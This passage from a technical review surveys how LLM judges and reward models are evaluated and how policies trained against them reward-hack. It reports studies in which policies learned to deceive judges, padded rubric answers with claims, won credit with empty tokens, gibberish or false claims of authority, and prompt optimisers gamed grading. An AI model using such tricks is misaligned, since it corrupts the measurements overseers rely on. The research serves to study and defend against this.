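The reference scores probably come from a model rather than from people. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same dataset, with reference scores from GPT-5 and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. The 2026 paper names GPT-5 as the judge. If both descriptions are right, GPT-5 agreed only weakly with its own earlier scores, which seems unlikely. The main result is therefore more reliable as an illustration of how the two correlations can differ than as a measurement of GPT-5.

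The gap also appeared with five other judges, which Landesberg tested on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

A strong judge can therefore be quite good at this job, although GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage if a closely related model produced the reference scores. The results also depend on which answers are tested. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the main judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, even though it was no better at separating the good answers.

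Developers usually draw all the candidates from one model, which can make them even more alike. In a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers from the same model, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 but recovered only 2% of the possible gain. That sample is too small for a reliable estimate. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) similarly found that small judges did about as well as large ones on RewardBench but fell behind when helping a model choose among its own outputs.

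### Pairwise judging as a remedy for ties

Landesberg tested whether pairwise judging could break the ties. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. When the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the judge almost always picked one answer, and 78.5% of its picks were right. Recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%.

These figures come from choosing between two answers. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately bad, which raises recovery for both methods. Results for choosing among four answers conflict.

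| Test | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2, 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of 4, 3,741 prompts, nearly all with some pairs missing | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of 4, all pairs, GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of 4, all pairs, GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the last two tests, which most resemble real use, pairwise judging did worse than separate scoring and used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are too small to prove that separate scoring is better. Still, a developer can't assume that the gain on pairs will carry over to larger groups.

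One possible reason is that a forced choice can turn a negligible difference into a winner, whereas a tie shows the developer that the judge sees no difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10. The model still picked winners when it compared the answers directly, and its picks often changed between runs. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that a judge's liking for irrelevant features sways its pairwise choices more than its separate scores.

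The other problem is that comparing every pair takes many calls, 6 for 4 answers and 120 for 16. A knockout tournament needs only *n* − 1 matches, or 15 for 16 answers, as *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) notes, but its result depends on which answers are paired. The best of 16 answers must also win four matches in a row, so if the judge gets each match right 80% of the time, independently, that answer wins only 41% of the time.

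*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise. The judge first compares each answer with two others, showing it first in one comparison and second in the other to offset position bias. It then compares the few answers that did best with all the others. With 16 answers and three chosen for the second round, the method takes 58 comparisons.

Kwok and colleagues also reduce ties without relying on a forced choice, by averaging the possible scores according to how likely the judge is to give each one. An LLM judge assigns a probability to every possible score before it writes one down. If it gives 15 a probability of 60% and 16 a probability of 40%, the average is 15.4. Another answer might get 90% and 10%, for an average of 15.1. The judge would normally write 15 for both answers, but the averages show which one it rated higher. On Terminal-Bench, a test of agents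 working at a computer's command line, written scores had tied in 27% of comparisons. Using averages over a 20-level scale, the judge preferred the correct attempt 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1% with the coarsest scale. Many providers don't reveal these probabilities, though Kwok and colleagues describe a workaround.

Breaking ties doesn't guarantee better choices. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. For many of the tied prompts, the averaged scores gave no useful information about which answer was better.

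### Matching the test to the job

| Job | Most costly error | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models over many prompts | Errors that favor one model | The judge's average error for each model |
| Flagging outputs for people to review | False alarms | Precision at the product's real failure rate, alongside the share of failures caught |
| Blocking harmful outputs automatically | Bad outputs that the judge accepts | The false-positive rate, in the sense used for rewards |
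| Picking the best of several answers | Wrong order among similar answers | Recovery and ties on answers from the developer's own model |

A rule for combining a judge's repeated runs can suit one job and be dangerous in another. Suppose a single run catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and the runs are independent. MagicSchool's rule, which flags an answer only if all five runs fail it, would almost eliminate false alarms but catch only 59% of harmful answers. Blocking an answer if any of the five runs fails it would catch nearly all harmful answers but also block about 5% of good ones. In practice, the runs would share some errors, which would narrow the difference between the two rules. Rohlfs and colleagues accept their unanimity rule for a review queue but say it would be wrong for live moderation.

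## What happens when a model is trained against a judge?

A developer tests a judge on a fixed set of outputs, but during training the judge's verdicts change what the model produces. The model learns to produce more of whatever scored well, so its outputs move away from those used to test the judge and towards those the judge rates highest, including any it overrates.

Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are good, 69.9% are bad, and 0.1% are bad in an unusual way that misleads the judge. The judge scores good answers 0.7, ordinary bad answers 0.2, and the misleading ones 1. If it accepts every answer scored above 0.5, its static accuracy is 99.9%.

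Training often includes a penalty for straying from the original policy, π₀. The penalty is λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new policy's outputs differ from the original's. The policy that best balances the judge's score *r* against this penalty gives each answer *y* the probability

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller λ means harder optimisation.

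| Penalty λ | Good answers | Misleading answers | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0.1% | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 6% | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 43% | 57% | 0.87 |
| 0.025 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 1.00 |

Training a model lightly against a judge triples the share of good answers, but training it harder almost eliminates them, even as the judge's average score keeps rising. A developer who watched only that score would think the model was steadily improving, much as good user ratings reassured OpenAI before its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

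### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

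The gold score first rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fit the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β).

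Best-of-*n* is a fairly mild form of optimization because its KL divergence, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, grows very slowly with *n*. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the judge picks from about 1,400 answers per prompt, and falls only to 1.16 with 60,000. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

Larger proxies and more labels led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but it overoptimised about as much. In this set-up, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

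The fall in the gold score points to errors other than ordinary random noise, such as rare answers that the proxy greatly overrates. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking answers with high proxy scores would keep raising the gold score, though more slowly than the proxy score.

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyses theoretically how far a developer should optimise, given the number of comparisons used to build the proxy.

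### How well does static accuracy predict the result?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether more accurate judges reliably produce better policies. If they did, a developer could choose a judge by its test score and would only need to stop training in time. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same preference data but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the improvement from training on the gold reward a policy achieved when it was trained on the proxy instead.

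Accuracy was a useful but loose predictor of the outcome, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. All ten models also differed in the same way, by the number of wrong labels they had learned from, so real judges with different kinds of flaws may be harder to compare.

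How well an accuracy test predicts the outcome also depends on which answers it contains. For PPO, the best predictor was the proxy's accuracy at telling excellent answers from average ones, while for best-of-n, its accuracy at telling average answers from poor ones was more informative. This makes sense because PPO pushes the policy further than best-of-n does, and a trained policy rarely writes the poor answers that make a test easy. With the same labeling budget, tests with more answers per prompt also predicted outcomes better.

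How well a reward model matches the policy it trains can matter too. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that some reward models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but lagged in PPO. These models were built on a different base from the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts.

### A test with human voters

Wen and colleagues' gold standard was itself a reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human judgments instead. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, comes from the group behind Arena and tests reward models on 16,038 human votes and on questions with checkable answers.

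To find out which test scores matter, the researchers used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers then used DPO to train a copy to prefer the top answer to a lower-ranked one. Visitors to Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models.

| Reward model used | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|
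| Athene 70B | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 |
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B) | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 |

The best reward model raised the score by 38 points, so voters would prefer the trained model to the original about 55% of the time. Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B scored 1228, so training closed three quarters of the gap to a model almost nine times as large. Some of the gain may come from a more appealing style, since the votes didn't measure whether answers were true. Still, human voters confirmed the gain, which makes it better evidence of success than a high score from another model.

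The four lowest-ranked reward models made no detectable difference, although one of them was by far the largest. InternLM2's 7B reward model also did better than its 20B version.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on human votes predicted the trained model's score better than any other measure they tried. The correlation was 0.77, but with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the trained model's score, perhaps partly because the researchers had picked reward models that already did well on it. A reward model's results in its weakest categories were a slightly better predictor than its average, as one would expect if policies learn to exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

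This experiment is a mild test of a judge. Each reward model scored answers only once, all from the original Llama, so it never scored any new kinds of answers the trained copies might have produced.

### An accurate reward can be a slow teacher

A judge can also rank every answer correctly and still be of little use in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that training depends on how far apart the judge's scores are, which accuracy doesn't measure because it depends only on their order.

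Suppose a policy writes four answers, all equally likely. From best to worst, judge A scores them 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and judge B scores them 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Judge A orders all six pairs correctly. Judge B orders five correctly and reverses the middle two answers, but the variance of its scores is 820 times as large.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time *T* needed to raise the true reward by a given amount has a lower limit that grows as the variance shrinks:

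$$T \geq c \cdot \left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The constant *c* depends on the policy, the size of the improvement and the KL penalty. In the example, the limit is about nine times higher for judge A than for judge B. GRPO's division by the standard deviation should reduce the problem because it magnifies small differences within a group, but it magnifies random errors just as much.

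The variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy with more variance sometimes led to better results than the true reward. But higher variance only makes training faster. A less accurate judge is still easier to exploit, and if its errors are large, the policy will learn to exploit them sooner.

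### Reasoning judges at Meta

Developers now often use judges that reason at length before giving a verdict, because these judges score better on static tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested whether they also produce better models when used in training. It covered general instructions, which have no answer key.

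The gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss 120B with its reasoning set to high, scored answers from 0 to 9. The other judges were smaller Qwen3 models fine-tuned to predict these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then learned to match its scores through reinforcement learning.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. With a reasoning judge, a full run took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which ran the judge. The compute required helps explain why most judges are evaluated only on static tests.

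The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on the static test (Krippendorff's alpha times 100) alongside what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Trained policies, according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |
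| 8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

Choosing a judge by its score on the static test would have meant choosing the wrong one. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge most often, but policies trained against it earned high scores from it while their scores from the gold judge fell. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less often than the 14B judge without rubrics, but policies trained against it earned high scores from the gold judge. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the reward hacking but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

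The reasoning judges that had skipped the imitation stage also failed, as did an 8B judge whose reasoning averaged only 43 tokens. A judge that averaged 200 tokens trained better policies, though not as good as those from the main 8B judge, which used 982.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing what users asked, so the reasoning judges' apparent success was misleading. The gold judge's scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the policies had discovered a trick that worked. Rewriting the gold judge's prompt several times did not stop the deception.

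The trick also worked on a judge that was not part of the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's, a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. The other two policies, from the Qwen family, scored much lower.

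A common safeguard is to check a trained policy with a stronger judge from a different family. The gold judge here was much larger than the training judges and came from OpenAI rather than Alibaba. It caught the simpler reward hacking that the non-reasoning judges had allowed but missed the deception, which became clear only when people read the answers.

The experiment shows that a weak model, given enough attempts, can find answers that fool much stronger models. It doesn't show that every reasoning judge will lead to deception, because the policies were small, the judges had learned their reasoning from the same gold judge that later graded the policies, and the training ran for a long time without a KL penalty.

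### School maths with an answer key

Open-ended tasks make it hard to measure what a policy has learned. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) therefore used primary-school word problems, where a program can check every final answer. The judge was given the problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. Wang used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges from several families, in 12 combinations.

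When a 0.5B policy was trained against a 3B Qwen judge, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while its accuracy on problems held out from training fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Average held-out accuracy never rose by more than 0.04, about the margin of error, in any of the 12 combinations.

Most of the answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions, fluently written. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. The policy gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B Qwen judge accepted the answer.

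The table shows how five judges performed against the 0.5B policy. The AUC is the chance that a judge, before training, scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The table gives false-positive rates for the start of training and for steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | AUC | False-positive rate | Held-out accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 9% |
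| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% |

Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to have smaller increases in false positives (a correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14), though even the best judge's false-positive rate tripled. Within each family, policies fooled the larger judge less. But modest differences on the static test became large ones in training. The 3B and 7B Qwen judges were only 0.04 apart in AUC, yet one ended up accepting 86% of wrong answers and the other 47%.

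One theory is that hacking depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Wang tested this by comparing a 3B judge six times the size of its 0.5B policy with a 7B judge five times the size of its 1.5B policy. If the theory were right, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to hack. Instead, the 0.5B policy hacked it about 3.5 times sooner. This suggests that the judge's own quality matters more than how far its capability exceeds the policy's, although the 12 combinations tested are too few to settle the question.

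In the run with the 3B judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy on held-out problems was almost unchanged after 50 steps when Wang took only its most likely answer to each problem. Its accuracy on practice answers, which it writes by random sampling, rose from 24% to 39%, so training would have looked successful to anyone who watched only those. Training had mostly made the policy more consistent in choosing answers that were already likely.

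Poor training settings could also explain the lack of progress, so Wang replaced the judge with the answer key. The 1.5B policy's held-out accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, which shows that the method could improve this policy, though training with the judges had not. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, within the margin of error, so the judges may not explain why it failed to improve. They probably did cause its decline, since its accuracy was still 32% after 150 steps with the answer key.

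All these judges were small and gave a one-word verdict without reasoning, and a program could have checked the answers. Much larger judges would catch an addition error like the one above, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would be as reliable against a capable policy on harder problems.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer has less to work out, so it should be harder to fool. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* applied this idea to open-ended instructions, where a reference is only one of many good answers. References from leading models made weaker judges much more accurate, and human-written references also improved stronger judges.

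The researchers then had models judge their own answers using reference answers and learn from the verdicts. Llama 3 8B reached 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard, and Qwen2.5 7B reached 70.0% and 74.1%. Both did clearly better than models that had only imitated the reference answers or had judged themselves without them. They did about as well as models trained with a specialized reward model.

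This is an advantage for developers who have no human preference data but can get answers from a better model. But LLM judges score both benchmarks, and the Meta study shows that an 8B model can score high on Arena-Hard by deceiving the judge. Human comparisons of the trained models would be stronger evidence.

### Reward hacking with rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rubrics leave less room for reward hacking by making the judge check specific criteria instead of forming a general impression. The researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with two judges. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-oss 120B, agreed with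 the panel on 92% of both.

At regular intervals during training, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Judge | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-oss 120B | Stayed at 15% to 21% | Stayed at 19% to 28% |

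Most of the apparent progress was false by the end of training with the weak judge. On HealthBench, the medical policy peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain. Training with the strong judge worked better, and the policy was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge marked a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only some of its parts. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. A judge that accepted Vicuna's backwards account of loan rates because the account mentioned loan rates would make this last mistake.

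Even a perfect judge can only apply the rubric it has. With the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

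Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics' design is responsible. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. Under this weighting, a policy can earn points by adding material, and the trained policies wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

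This part of the study used only LLM judges, and no doctors compared the two models' answers. The panel may be biased, for instance by penalizing long answers more than patients would. HealthBench can't resolve this, because about three quarters of the weight in its rubrics also goes to things an answer should include. But such a bias can't easily explain the drop in factual correctness.

Several 2026 papers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at every training step so that the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for a similar reason. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge so that researchers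 can see when a policy starts to exploit them.

A developer can also try to stop training before reward hacking makes the policy worse. *Rubric Dropout* grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and treats a widening gap between their scores as a sign of hacking. This would have caught the weak judge's errors at Scale AI but not the deception at Meta, which also fooled the stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They show the policy the rubric and measure how much less likely its answers would have been without it. In their four main runs, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

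### Optimising prompts against a judge

A system can exploit a judge even if nobody changes a model's weights. In prompt optimisation, one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that a judge scores higher. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops, mostly on legal and commercial contracts.

In one case, the judge favored explanations that contained certain standard terms. The optimiser added instructions to open every explanation with a paragraph full of these terms, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses. In another case, a software bug had reversed some human labels, so the judge marked correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

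A loop can optimise the judge itself. Wahi's team tuned the prompt of a judge that rates code from 1 to 5. Its ratings matched the reference scores 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. The full set includes the original 15, so if 80% of those still matched, only 41% of the other 39 did.

Part of that drop may come from the labels. Senior engineers rated the first 15 directories, but a model adjusted to agree with the engineers rated the rest. Either way, a developer who knew only the 80% figure would have trusted the judge far too much.

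In one early attempt to tune this judge, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving usable ratings. The software then filled in a 3 for everything. Since 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimisation loop selected the broken prompt as the best.

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric with clearer definitions and stricter rules also failed to raise agreement above the original 46.3%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring, rather than afterwards, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories.

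The loops also produced at least one improvement that seems to be real. On the largest set of contract tasks, Wahi let the optimiser see 81 cases and held back 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases it had seen and by 10.5 points on the held-back cases, so the new instructions did more than fit the examples. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, though repeating a test usually changed the result by at most one case. The same judge graded both groups, so a change that raised its scores without improving the work would also have raised both pass rates.

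## Can developers tell before training which flaws a model will exploit?

Before training, a developer can show a judge deliberately bad answers and record which ones it accepts. This reveals some of the judge's flaws, but not which of them the model will learn to exploit.

### An accurate verifier that failed in training

A verifier is a judge that compares an answer with a reference answer. Many verifiers accept answers with no content, even though the comparison looks easy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model they were training had stopped solving problems and was writing fewer than 30 tokens, often just a stock phrase for introducing a solution, and the verifier kept rewarding it.

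They then gave verifiers ten empty answers on five sets of questions. Some were stock openings, and others were a punctuation mark or a blank space.

| Verifier | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |

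The larger Qwen model agrees with people better than the smaller one does, but it accepts five times as many empty answers. Agreement tests don't detect this because they use ordinary answers, which nearly always contain some attempt at a solution.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B policy on maths problems. A rule-based program compared its answers with the reference, and a small DeepSeek model re-examined any answer the program rejected. The policy's average benchmark score reached 57.3, against 55.0 with the program alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the DeepSeek model to be a better verifier. Among answers the program had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

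The policy exploited the more accurate verifier but not the original. After about 450 training iterations, its reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell, because the policy had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of gibberish.

Testing both verifiers with fake answers didn't explain why the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier but not the original. The original accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8%, while the fine-tuned version accepted empty symbols 29.5% of the time and gibberish 10.6%. The fine-tuned version therefore looked safer against gibberish, even though gibberish was one of the two tricks the policy used. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policy was too weak to exploit the original's flaws.

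### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that training can reinforce a trick only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewards it can expect to earn per training step at the start:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here *N* is the number of answers per step, *p̂* is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern.

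Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. In 2% of them it makes an unsupported claim of correctness, and the judge accepts 60% of those, so the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1 rewarded answers per step. Another 0.5% consist of a lone symbol, and the judge accepts 90% of those, so the exposure is about 1.2. The judge is worse at rejecting the symbol, but the policy should exploit the unsupported claim first because it earns rewards more than twice as often.

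Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will begin. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, doubling the exposure about halved the time before it began. Their fitted curve predicts a start near training step 89 for the unsupported claim and near step 243 for the symbol, if there were no other flaw for the policy to exploit first.

### Testing the forecast

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen policy with GRPO on maths problems with whole-number answers. They tracked 14 patterns, including empty symbols, gibberish, stock openings, claims of correctness and instructions addressed to the grader. The policy produced these on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, which implies an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every one.

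The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with fake ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three starting policies. The pattern that exploited a given flaw in the judge could then be common in one run and rare in another, which let the researchers separate the policy's contribution from the judge's.

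The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Exploitation began when a pattern's share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs.

The table compares the possible forecasts across the 24 runs with the four main judges. AUROC, called AUC earlier, is the chance that an exploited pattern gets a higher score than an unexploited one, so random guessing gets 0.5.

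| Forecast based on | AUROC | First exploited pattern named, out of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 | 6 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 0.847 | 2 |
| The judge's static accuracy | 0.379 | Cannot rank patterns |

Exposure's lead over the false-positive rate looks small in the AUROC column, probably because the judge hardly ever accepts many of the patterns, which makes them easy to rule out. The last column is the harder test. In five of the 12 runs, the policy first exploited a pattern that was neither the one it produced most often nor the one the judge accepted most often.

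A forecast that treated judges with lower static accuracy as riskier did worse than guessing. Higher accuracy clearly didn't protect these judges from exploitation, but four judges are too few to show that it makes a judge easier to exploit.

Six further runs tested the forecast with a smaller share of planted examples. Each had only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and the researchers recorded their predictions before training. In one run, the policy made a false claim of authority in 2.1% of its answers, and the judge accepted 61% of these. The policy gave an empty explanation in 0.6% of its answers, and the judge accepted 90% of those. The policy came to exploit the false claim of authority, as exposure predicted. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in all six runs. The judge's false-positive rate alone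 gave the wrong prediction in four runs, and the pattern's frequency in the policy's answers alone gave the wrong prediction in the other two.

The same experiment helps explain why the accurate, fine-tuned verifier failed. Lyu and colleagues tested it and the original DeepSeek model on the exact fake answers they had planted, rather than averaging over many variants. The fine-tuned verifier accepted an empty symbol on 63% of problems and a stock opening on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one. That was the only run in which the original's highest exposure passed 1.92, the lowest level at which exploitation occurred in the main runs.

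Fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the gap. The fine-tuned verifier saw the question and the two answers, while the original saw only the answers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the share of empty answers that Qwen2.5 72B accepted fell from 87.6% to zero on primary-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. Nobody has tested the two DeepSeek verifiers in training with the same prompt, so the better accuracy and the greater vulnerability may have different causes.

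### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues ran each of the four main judges on a set of hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts, and a set of easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse.

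GRPO rewards an answer for beating the others in its group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

When the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47, but when it accepts seven, each gets 0.35. (These values are slightly lower than in the earlier GRPO example because they use the sample standard deviation.) A fake answer therefore gets a larger push on a hard prompt, where it is often the only one accepted, than on an easy prompt, where it shares the credit with several correct answers.

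For training to reinforce a pattern, the pattern must also score better than the policy's average answer. Suppose the judge accepts answers with a certain pattern 60% of the time. Training reinforces the pattern on hard prompts where the judge accepts 20% of all answers, but discourages it on easy prompts where the judge accepts 64%. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this, the AUROC rose to 0.993.

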